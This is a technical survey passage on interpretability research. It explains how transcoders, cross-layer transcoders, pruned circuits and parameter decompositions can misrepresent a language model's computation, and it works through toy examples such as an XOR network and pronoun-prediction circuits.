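Researchers disagree about whether transcoder features improve on neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are imperfect copies of neurons, and expresses doubt that this kind of dictionary can separate neurons in superposition within one layer.

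Ameisen and colleagues had found the opposite, that transcoders clearly beat neurons in all their comparisons. The way they selected neurons may explain part of the difference. They set every activation below a threshold to zero, which discards strong negative activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* recommends keeping the 64 or so strongest neurons and treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

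Using neurons would not remove interference, since neurons in different layers also communicate through a residual stream with too few dimensions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) decompose a model's parameters rather than its activations. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the components that such decompositions produce.

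### Training sparse connections from the start

Researchers can make sparse connections part of the training objective instead of filtering weights after training. A sparsely connected transcoder has a mask with a 0 or 1 for every virtual weight. Training adjusts the mask and the features together and penalises the number of connections. Each feature then depends on only a few earlier features, which are the same on every prompt. The mask can keep a negative weight between two features that are never active together, so it can preserve inhibition that ERA and TWERA miss.

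The number of possible connections is a serious obstacle, since a transcoder with 30 million features, like the largest one for Haiku, has hundreds of trillions of feature pairs. The penalty could also hide real edges, because a transcoder limited to a few connections per feature has to drop most of an effect that is spread across many connections, or produce it in another way.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) applies the same idea to the language model itself. Its models have mostly zero weights from the start of training, and their circuits are unusually easy to understand. Sparser weights make a model less capable, though larger models improve the trade-off between capability and interpretability. Keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters remains difficult, and results on explaining existing dense models with the method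 are preliminary. Turner and colleagues add that pushing weights towards sparsity is not the same as preserving what the original model does.

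## Cross-layer transcoders: several steps drawn as one

Transcoders aren't trained to follow the model's own steps, so a summary graph can contain a connection that the transcoder uses but the original model never had. Cross-layer transcoders are especially prone to this because a feature that reads from an early layer can write the result of a much later layer.

### A memorised input

The simplest known case is Olah's single-layer absolute-value network, which computes each output with two neurons:

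yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

When the training data repeats the input p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), the transcoder learns a feature that memorises it and adds this to the output:

p · ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. The feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, so it correctly writes 1 to each of the first three outputs. The ordinary features for those coordinates rotate during training so that they stay inactive on p. If x₁ falls to 0.5, the model outputs 0.5, 1 and 1, but the memorised feature gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5.

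The Jacobian makes the error visible. It is a matrix that records how much each output changes in response to a small change in each input. For the first three coordinates at p, the two Jacobians are

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model, y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Transcoder, y₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transcoder, y₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transcoder, y₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

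The six extra edges are spurious. Olah varied how often p occurred and how strongly training penalised activity, and found that the product of the two determined whether the memorised feature appeared. Such a feature can be correct. Language models very likely memorise some text, and if a model has memorised p, its transcoder should have a feature for it.

### Matching the Jacobians

Olah's proposed remedy is to add the disagreement between the Jacobians to the training loss:

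‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between entries, which comes to 6 in the example. Computing whole Jacobians for a large model would be extremely expensive, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector v and compares the results:

‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

This equals the full penalty, up to a constant, when averaged over many random vectors. If each entry of v is randomly 1 or −1, the example gives 12 when all three signs agree (a quarter of the time) and 4 otherwise, for an average of 6. Each comparison needs only ordinary backpropagation. In the toy model, the extra penalty removed the memorised feature, but the features for the three coordinates remained slightly rotated.

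However, a transcoder can satisfy the Jacobian penalty without copying the mechanism. At x = 1, the feature ReLU(100x − 99.9) has an activation of only 0.1, so it barely adds to the sparsity penalty, but its gradient is 100. A few such features can correct the Jacobian while contributing almost nothing to the output. In research on adversarial attacks, the same trick is called gradient masking.

A perfect match may also be undesirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, its Jacobian contains one strong pattern for the active feature and nine weak ones for the rest. Olah regards the weak patterns as by-products of superposition and sees no reason for a transcoder to copy them. A Jacobian also describes only the effects of small changes to the sampled inputs.

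In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of transcoders and those of the MLPs they replace in Anthropic's 18-layer research model. The similarity appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew, which is worrying because larger transcoders reconstruct the MLPs' outputs better. The mismatch is partly due to the structure of transcoders. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of one rank-one matrix per active feature, so with 50 active features its rank cannot exceed 50, whereas the MLP's Jacobian can have a much higher rank.

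### A network with two real steps

Olah's transcoder replaced one layer, so it could only get the connections within that layer wrong. A transcoder that spans several layers can also leave out a step in the computation. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Lange and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in a network whose weights they had all chosen by hand.

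The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Suppose a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1. Then e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and f = ReLU(−3) = 0. One of e and f is active, which means that a and b differ. Similarly, g = 0 and h = 1. The second layer computes i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the answer is true. If d changes to −1, both g and h are 0, and i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

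Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and none from the second layer. It had replaced a two-step calculation with a look-up table. Four of the features each activate for one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and write both the correct values of e to h and the final answer i. The other four each activate for a case in which one of the XORs is false, and cancel the corresponding values.

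In a summary graph of this transcoder, an edge runs from the feature for "a and d true, b and c false" directly to the answer. This rerouted edge is spurious because nothing in the first layer of the original network writes to i. It also replaces four hidden edges, from e, f, g and h to i. The edges from the inputs to e, f, g and h are correct.

An ordinary transcoder for each layer also reproduced every output, and it kept the second step. Its second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and fired only when the answer was true. Overwriting e with 0 between the layers on the example input would make the original network compute i = ReLU(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 0. The cross-layer transcoder would still give 1, because its first-layer feature has already written the answer and no later feature reads e.

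| On the example input | Original network | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of i | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Active in the second layer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Value of i after setting e to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A graph with the missing step can still predict the network's answers, because a look-up table and a two-step calculation agree on all 16 possible inputs. But it wrongly predicts what would happen if a researcher disabled part of the network. It is also easy to cover every case when there are only 16 inputs. A language model receives inputs that were not in its transcoder's training data, and on those a table and a calculation can give different answers.

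### Why the shortcut is cheap

The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use charges each active feature

λ · tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a)

where a is the feature's activation, λ and c are constants, and d is a single long vector made by joining everything the feature writes to all layers. Suppose it writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers. The joined vector then has length √N, not N. For 16 layers that is 4, so the transcoder gets 16 layers' worth of output for a norm only four times as large.

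The tanh function further reduces the relative penalty on features that write to many layers, because it flattens out at 1. With c · a = 1 and leaving out λ, the penalty is tanh(1) = 0.76 for a feature that writes to one layer and tanh(4) = 0.999 for one that writes to 16. Sixteen separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total penalty of 12.2. Some transcoders cap the number of active features instead of using this penalty, and a feature counts the same toward the cap however many layers it writes to.

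Doing a deep calculation in one layer usually takes many more features. To check ten XORs instead of two, the two-step version needs 21 neurons, while a look-up table of the kind the transcoder learned needs a feature for each of the 1,024 combinations that make the answer true. But the penalty counts only active features, and a look-up table may activate just one on any given input, so the penalty may not discourage the shortcut. The constraint is instead the size of the dictionary, which rules out a full table for most of what a language model does but leaves room for tables of common phrases and facts.

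### Signs of the shortcut in language models

If the penalty favours early features that write to many layers, cross-layer transcoders should have more active features in early layers than per-layer transcoders do. Lange and colleagues trained both kinds on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active. In the cross-layer transcoder, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, which they trained jointly on the same summed loss, the numbers were similar across layers, so the activations don't explain the imbalance.

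The pattern is less extreme in a larger model. Zhuo and colleagues let training distribute 360 active features per token across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. Layer 16 received the most, 14.4, and across layers 5 to 27 the allocation closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct (a correlation of 0.85). But layer 3 received 13.8 features despite being easy to reconstruct, and the allocation shrank steadily over the final layers to 0.9 in the last one. Most of these late layers are not easy to reconstruct, since about a quarter of their variance stayed unexplained when each layer had a fixed ten features. Features from earlier layers were supplying part of their reconstruction. A concentration in the first layer may therefore be peculiar to GPT-2 or to how Lange and colleagues trained their transcoder, but the early bias appears in both models.

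Feature counts do not show which features determine an answer, so Lange and colleagues built attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B on dozens of prompts. The prompts were a mixture of memorised texts, hand-written prompts and ordinary sentences from the internet. They added up the positive edges layer by layer. The total grew roughly in proportion to depth with per-layer transcoders, but with a cross-layer transcoder, features in layers 0 and 1 accounted for nearly all of it.

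The theory predicts this, but there are other possible explanations. Different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. A feature that the model computes early and then keeps will also count towards an early layer in a cross-layer graph, even though no step is missing.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* provides related evidence from two open cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more of its output a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in the layer it read from, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The paper calls this result preliminary. The correlation cannot distinguish shortcuts from legitimate mergers, because a feature that represents the joint work of several layers would also not resemble a single neuron.

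### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The two kinds of transcoder can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model is reciting a text. The MIT licence, a standard software licence, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "and/or" with almost 100 per cent probability. Lange and colleagues asked whether the model had simply memorised the sequence.

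In the per-layer graph, the prediction comes from two groups of late features. One promotes "sell", "sold", "sale" and related words. The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in that form, such as "build", "install" and "bake". Earlier features recognise the "and/or" construction and the context of a software licence. A few direct connections from words typical of the licence may represent memorisation. On this account, the model always uses its general knowledge of grammar, and memorisation adds a correction.

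The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the verb features, but it has a feature that promotes "sell" and one that fires on the commas in this particular list. Both connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that either identify single words or fire on almost everything. According to this graph, the model looks up the continuation without using general grammar.

Lange and colleagues tested the verb features outside the licence. The features fired where expected in 11 of 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. When they reversed the features at a modest strength, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". In a licence they had made up, the same change pushed the model towards "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

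These experiments are good evidence that the model has a direction that controls the form of a verb in any text, and that the cross-layer transcoder lacks a feature for it. They are weaker evidence about what normally produces "sell". Changing a direction by hand shows that later layers respond to it, but not that the model relies on it when completing the licence. The features also missed nine of the 20 lists. The cross-layer transcoder might lack such a feature because its dictionary was too small, rather than because of a shortcut. Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer account could be right in this case.

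Which account is correct matters in practice, because a model that applies grammar should cope with a reworded licence, whereas one that looks up the sequence might not. Similarly, a transcoder that represents calculations as look-ups would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a model works out an intermediate result or recalls an answer.

### What merging features gets right

Cross-layer features exist because models often strengthen the same feature over many layers, and a per-layer graph draws each repetition as if it were a new step. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaced all of them with features in layer 1.

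To measure the effect, Ameisen and colleagues calculated how much of the influence on the output travels along paths of at most ℓ steps:

P(ℓ) = Σₑ [A + A² + … + A^ℓ](output, e), summed over the prompt's token embeddings e

Here A is the matrix of normalised absolute edges used for pruning. If 60 per cent of the influence took two steps and 40 per cent took three, the average path length would be 2.4. For one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average was 2.3 in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Both used dictionaries of 10 million features.

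Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to break. If a per-layer dictionary lacks a feature for one link in a chain, a researcher tracing back from the answer cannot get past that point. If the dictionaries had a 90 per cent chance of capturing each link, they would capture all of a seven-link chain only 48 per cent of the time. A single cross-layer feature avoids this risk because it has no intermediate links.

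But path length does not measure correctness, because a path gets shorter both when repeated features are merged and when a real step is lost. In the XOR network, the path from an input to the answer passes through two features in the per-layer version and one in the cross-layer version, and the longer path is the correct one. Ameisen and colleagues saw this risk in their own example. In their per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this reinforcement. If it occurs in the original model, the cross-layer graph has left out a real interaction along with the repetitions.

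A per-layer graph is not a reliable record of the model either. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active on a token. Each layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, which a good transcoder should recover. A per-layer transcoder of the same width and sparsity matched one layer's output almost perfectly, with a normalised error of 0.01, but the cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest learned one averaged only 0.709. This average counts rarely used neurons as much as frequently used ones, which may exaggerate the problem, but it shows that a transcoder can closely match a layer's output even when its learned vectors differ considerably from the true ones.

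In ordinary models the match is probably worse. For one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a per-layer transcoder and the MLP. Features that closely copy a single neuron reached about 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. The other features also tended to change when the researchers retrained a transcoder with a different random seed. Only 22,000 of the roughly one million features in a dictionary had a close match in the second run.

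The verb features in the MIT licence graph could be an artifact of one training run. The steering experiments make that less likely, since an arbitrary direction probably wouldn't change the tense of verbs in several texts. Looking for the same features in transcoders trained with other seeds would be a useful further check.

### Cutting the link between two layers

Comparing two transcoders shows whether they differ but not which is right, so Lange and colleagues recommend an experiment on the original model. They distinguish two arrangements that a cross-layer transcoder may draw identically. In one, neighbouring layers act like a single large MLP, each reading the same input and adding to the same feature. In the other, an early layer computes an intermediate value and a later layer uses it to compute something new.

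Disabling a neuron cannot show whether two layers add to a feature separately or carry out two steps of one calculation. If two layers each add 3 to a feature, for a total of 6, disabling the neuron in either layer lowers the total to 3. In a two-step calculation, disabling either neuron also reduces the result, so both layers look necessary in both cases.

The informative experiment removes only what the early layer wrote from the later layer's input, leaving both neurons working. If the two layers work side by side, the later one still reads the original input and adds its 3, so the total stays at 6, but if the later layer depends on an intermediate value, the result disappears. In the XOR network, the second neuron would receive 0 from each of e, f, g and h and compute ReLU(−1) = 0 on every input, which proves that the missing step is real.

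The experiment was easy in the XOR network because every value had its own direction. In a language model, a researcher must first find the direction that carries the intermediate value, and removing it may disturb other features that overlap with it. Chains of amplification are also difficult, because if a Copenhagen feature in one layer drives a Copenhagen feature in the next, cutting the link weakens the result even though the model has computed nothing new. Lange and colleagues suggest a second criterion for such cases. If the early layer's output is nearly perpendicular to the later layer's, the early layer has computed something different, and a graph should show it as a separate step.

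A quicker check can identify the layers that most need this experiment. If many neurons in a layer are active and ablating them changes the answer, but the transcoder has no active features there, the graph probably attributes that layer's computation to other layers.

### Attempts to prevent the shortcut

The most direct remedy is to penalize a feature separately for every layer it writes to. With vectors of length 1, writing to N layers would then count as N instead of √N. Lange and colleagues consider this the most promising change. In an early informal trial on Qwen 3, however, it made little difference to how the active features were spread across layers, and it made the penalty harder to tune. The tanh function may be part of the reason. In the earlier example, it turns a norm of 4 into a penalty of 0.999, so raising the norm to 16 adds almost nothing.

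Another option is to limit how many layers each feature can write to. In a model with 80 layers, a full cross-layer transcoder needs 3,240 sets of output weights, one for each pairing of a layer that features read from with a layer they can write to. If each feature can write to only five layers, the number falls to about 400, and training takes much less compute. Features could no longer write directly from the first layer to the last, but they could still skip a step within their five layers, and the graph would again show a long-lived feature as a chain of separate ones. Penalising uneven feature counts carries a different risk, because it could produce spurious features for a layer that does little.

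Researchers have had more success with single layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes transcoders whose features are initialised in the directions of the model's neurons instead of random directions. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the share of features that ended up at least loosely aligned with a neuron rose from 11 to 92 per cent, and the transcoder's Jacobian moved closer to the MLP's.

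Lindsey and colleagues instead built the MLP's replacement from many small linear transformations, only a few of which are active for any input. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, whereas one transformation can map different inputs to different outputs, so it can cover cases that would each need a separate transcoder feature. In the 18-layer model, these replacements matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of parameters and active units. In a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest of them also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than transcoders that used 1,024 times as much computation.

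The gain in accuracy makes the graphs harder to read. A transformation has no fixed output direction, so it cannot be an ordinary node. Lindsey and colleagues instead attach it as a label to the edge between two features. Some labels make sense, but others seem redundant, such as a "France" transformation on the edge from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

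## Pruned circuits that perform a task the model never learned

A transcoder can introduce connections that the model lacks because it is a separately trained substitute. A circuit made by deleting parts of the model can also do things that the full model does not, even though it contains only the model's own neurons and weights. This can happen when an optimiser chooses what to delete, because optimising that choice is a form of training.

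### Choosing nodes with a trained mask

A mask gives every node a 1 if it stays in the circuit and a 0 if it goes. If xᵢ is the activation of node i, and x̄ᵢ is its average over the training text, the pruned model uses

mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̄ᵢ

so a deleted node outputs the same constant on every prompt. The optimiser looks for the mask that minimises

task loss + λ · Σᵢ mᵢ

The task loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer, so a loss of 0.15 means that p is typically about 0.86. The sum is the number of nodes that remain. If λ is 0.0001, deleting a node lowers the total loss if it raises the task loss by less than 0.0001.

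A mask value jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no useful gradient. The algorithm therefore stores a continuous number for each node, and sets the mask value mᵢ to 1 when that number is positive and to 0 otherwise. When it calculates how to change the number, it replaces the jump with a smooth slope.

Pruning an attribution graph is much more constrained than training a mask, because it ranks nodes by a score calculated before anything is deleted. Training adjusts the mask according to the pruned model's output, and there are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000. The task loss also compares the circuit's answers only with the correct answers, not with the original model's.

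### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI extracted circuits this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that training with sparse weights is a straightforward way to be sure a model has no interference weights. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

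The tasks were 20 simple choices between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. At any given task loss, circuits from a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

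Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, deleting only the circuit, and this severely damaged the model's performance. Their best evidence comes from a task about closing nested lists. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal. As expected, the full model started closing long nested lists wrongly, and so did dense models of similar ability.

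Gao and colleagues chose mean ablation after trying to replace deleted nodes' values with those from a paired prompt, which gave better scores but worse circuits. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so the nodes that copy the name had the same value in both, and deleting them seemed to do no harm. They still call mean ablation an imperfect measure of faithfulness. In early tests, their circuits did much worse under a stricter standard, which lets a deleted node take any value it has on ordinary text.

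### A circuit for a nonsense task

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on two-layer transformers trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and on the third task, two of the three did. Drori made one important change, setting deleted nodes to zero instead of their mean, because this usually gave much smaller circuits.

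The simplest task is to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". A circuit of about 10 nodes does this well. Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, so a target sentence might read "when leo went to the woods, is". A model trained on stories had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a task loss below 0.05, which means over 95 per cent accuracy. The circuit had to pick the target from the whole vocabulary, not just the two words.

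The circuit uses abilities the model already has. The model distinguishes male from female names, and it must have some way to promote "is" and "when", since both are common words, but it has no rule linking a name's gender to either word. If someone presented the 30 nodes as an account of how the model treats names, the links from gender to these two words would be spurious, even though every node and weight in the diagram comes from the model.

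Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needs three times as many nodes as the real one. But a 30-node circuit is still small, and a researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour won't usually know how many nodes a genuine mechanism needs. Drori had suspected a problem because earlier researchers had found masks that perform well on vision tasks even in networks with random weights.

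### What changes inside the pruned model

Circuits for real tasks can also misrepresent the model. One pronoun circuit uses a single attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. But the circuit contains none of the nodes that determine where the head attends, so every position gets a score of zero and the head spreads its attention evenly.

The circuit still works because the nodes it copies from are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. Suppose a prompt has eight tokens and the copied value is 8 on the name and 0 on the rest. A head that gives the name 90 per cent of its attention moves 7.2 to the last position. A head with even attention moves 1, which is a weaker signal but still carries only the gender of the name. The diagram therefore omits the step in which the model finds the name, along with all the edges that lead into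 it. An attribution graph also omits what caused an attention pattern, but it keeps the pattern the model used.

Nodes can also change what they respond to. Drori gives three examples:

| Node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, node 1651 | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Layer 1 attention output, node 244 | Its final value depends on the gender of the first name | Its final value does not depend on the first name |
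| Layer 1 MLP output, node 1455 | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | Does not distinguish questions from statements at the end of a sentence |

A node's activation depends on its inputs, and pruning removes most of them. The change in node 1651 could be fairly harmless. If its activation in the full model is 1 on male names and 0 on female ones, removing an input that adds 1 for every name changes these values to 0 and −1, but the difference between the genders stays the same. The changes in the other two nodes are more serious, because these nodes carry information in the pruned model that they do not carry in the full one. A label based on their pruned activations would be wrong for the full model, which is the one people use.

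### The same training prompts, two different rules

A circuit can also follow a different rule from the model's. Drori's second task uses prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him" because the pronoun refers to the first name. The two names always had opposite genders in the prompts used for pruning, so choosing the pronoun that matches the first name fit just as well as choosing the one that does not match the second.

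Prompts with two names of the same gender distinguish the rules. The full model was right on 89 per cent of opposite-gender prompts and 81 per cent of same-gender ones, so it must rely mainly on the first name. Given the eight-point drop, the second name may also have some influence.

Drori pruned this model 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders. In 77 runs the task loss fell below 0.15. Many of these 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, so they had implemented the rule about the second name. They would have passed any test that used prompts like those in the pruning set.

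Drori's circuits came from the same model and settings but give opposite answers to new prompts, so unlike those in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they are not interchangeable. Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning set would rule out this particular mistake, but only a researcher who had already thought of the wrong rule would know to add them.

### The layer-normalisation loophole

A few nodes can have the same effect as many partly because layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that promotes the correct answer, and the whole stream has a size of 20. After normalisation, the amount in that direction is 10/20 = 0.5. A circuit with only five of these nodes adds 0.5 in total. If deleting everything else has shrunk the stream to a size of 1, normalisation again gives 0.5/1 = 0.5, and the circuit appears to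 perform as well as the full set.

Drori confirmed that the stream is smaller in pruned models just before the last normalisation. To stop pruning from shrinking the divisors, Drori ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved its divisors and used them in the pruned model. In the example, the five nodes would then contribute only 0.5/20 = 0.025. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach any given loss, as this explanation predicts.

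On same-gender prompts, freezing the divisors made circuits from the larger of two sparse models generalise better, but made those from the smaller one generalise worse. Drori had not expected this and suggests that the pruning settings may have been lucky for one model and unlucky for the other, since they came from a single search for each model and task and all 100 runs shared them. Drori still thinks freezing the divisors is right in principle, though it clearly isn't enough.

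After pruning, Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift the final logits to reduce the loss, which can turn a slight preference for the right token into a confident one. They say it is unclear whether this step is sound in general.

### How deletions can cancel

Normalisation amplifies weak signals, but a search over masks could go wrong even without it. Suppose six nodes add 7, 4, 2, −3, −1 and −6 to a word's score, for a total of 3 in the full model. A circuit that keeps only the 4 and the −1 also gives 3, although it deletes the two nodes with the largest effects, because the four deleted values cancel out (7 + 2 − 3 − 6 = 0). A circuit that keeps only the −6 suppresses a word that the full model promotes.

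The same freedom lets a search reproduce the model's answer without most of the nodes that produced it, or reach an answer that the model would not give. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition wrote in a reply to Drori's post that, in a very large graph, one can get almost any result with very few nodes by deleting important nodes whose effects cancel in just the right way.

Deleting only the circuit does not reveal the problem. Without the 4 and −1 nodes, the other four nodes give 0, so the circuit looks necessary as well as sufficient. It is necessary, but the diagram leaves out other nodes that are also necessary.

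Gao and colleagues had defended mean ablation by arguing that pushing a model into implausible states should harm its performance much more often than help it. That is reasonable for random deletions, but an optimiser searches for the exceptions, and Drori's nonsense circuit suggests that it can find them. The evidence against mean ablation is less direct, because Drori used zero ablation. In hindsight, Drori thinks that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. In another reply to the post, a commenter reports the opposite pattern from their own experiments, in which zero ablation generally gave larger circuits than mean ablation.

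### Parameter decomposition and partial deletions

The cancellation in the example depends on deleting all four nodes together. If a test restores only the −3 and the −6, the score falls from 3 to −6. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) build tests of this kind into their method for decomposing a model's parameters. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

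They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ꜀ U꜀V꜀ᵀ + Δ

Each piece, called a subcomponent, reads one direction (V꜀) and writes one direction (U꜀). Δ is whatever the subcomponents don't capture, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The 24 decomposed matrices have about 10,000 subcomponents in use. On average, 205 of them matter at each position in a text.

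A second network predicts the importance g of each subcomponent at each position, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is also between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays whole whatever r is. If g is 0, r decides how much of it remains. Setting every r to 0 gives ordinary deletion. Stochastic ablation draws each r at random. Adversarial ablation uses a second optimiser to find the values of r that change the model's output most. Training penalises changes in the output under both random and adversarial values, and also penalises the number of important subcomponents. If two subcomponents cancel each other, deleting both does no harm but deleting one does, so the method has to count both as important.

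Random values alone were not enough, because they test the average case. A decomposition can do well on average even when particular combinations of deletions ruin its output.

### One prompt, two graphs

Bushnaq and colleagues show how much this matters on the prompt "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 (a loss of 0.53). They kept the subcomponents fixed and searched twice for a small set that still predicts "her". The first search used ordinary deletion and kept 6 subcomponents. The second used random and adversarial values together and kept 150. The table gives the probability of "her" for each graph under each kind of deletion, with the loss in brackets.

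| Treatment of everything outside the graph | 6 subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 0.895 (0.11) | 1.000 (0.00) |
| Random partial deletion | 0.969 (0.03) | 0.999 (0.00) |
| Adversarial partial deletion | below 0.0005 (above 7.6) | 0.443 (0.81) |

The small graph is easy to read. One path carries the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost" through attention in the last layer, and the other detects that "lost" is a verb that a pronoun could follow. The graph looks better than the model on an ordinary test, but the adversarial test destroys the prediction by changing only subcomponents that were left out of the graph as irrelevant. A graph pruned with random values had 14 subcomponents and failed just as badly.

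The six subcomponents are real and correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the two leading paths in the large graph. They are enough to promote "her", but they do not suppress paths that would predict other words, so the small graph is wrong because of what it omits.

A similar six-part graph for "The prince lost his crown." is more misleading. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt through it, it output "his". They suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it. If so, the small graph includes this default but omits the computation that overrides it. The larger graphs for the two prompts have 150 and 160 subcomponents, 95 of which they share.

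A second example shows that the choice of test can hide a layer's importance. On the prompt "< u , v >", the full model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547, and removing the relevant attention outputs in layer 1 lowers this to 0.015. Removing them from the graph lowers the probability to 0.021 under adversarial deletion but leaves it at about 1 under ordinary deletion. A researcher who used only ordinary deletion would conclude that the attention in layer 1 does not matter.

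The larger graph for the princess is also an incomplete account. It gives "her" a probability of 0.443 under adversarial deletion, which is below the model's 0.586, and 1.000 under ordinary deletion, which is far above it. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a graph that gives "her" a high probability, not one that matches the model's uncertainty, although the method allows for a loss that does the latter. The graph is also 25 times the size of the small one, and they traced its two main paths but did not try to understand the rest.

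### How strong the adversary should be

A strong enough adversary can break a sound circuit too. Suppose a model stores 100 unrelated circuits that are inactive on the current prompt. Because of superposition, 50 of them still add 0.2 each to the output, and the other 50 subtract 0.2 each. These contributions cancel, and random partial deletions would typically change the output by about 0.6. An adversary that deletes only the negative contributions changes it by 10. By a strict standard, all 100 circuits would then belong in the diagram, although the model isn't using any of them.

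The leaks cancel in the same way as the deleted nodes in the six-node example, but a missing mechanism should cause errors on many prompts, whereas leaks that line up on one prompt will seldom line up on another. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for every prompt in a batch. They can't do this for the graph of a single prompt, so they let the adversary change only the subcomponents that are already active on that prompt according to the decomposition, and they vary the others at random.

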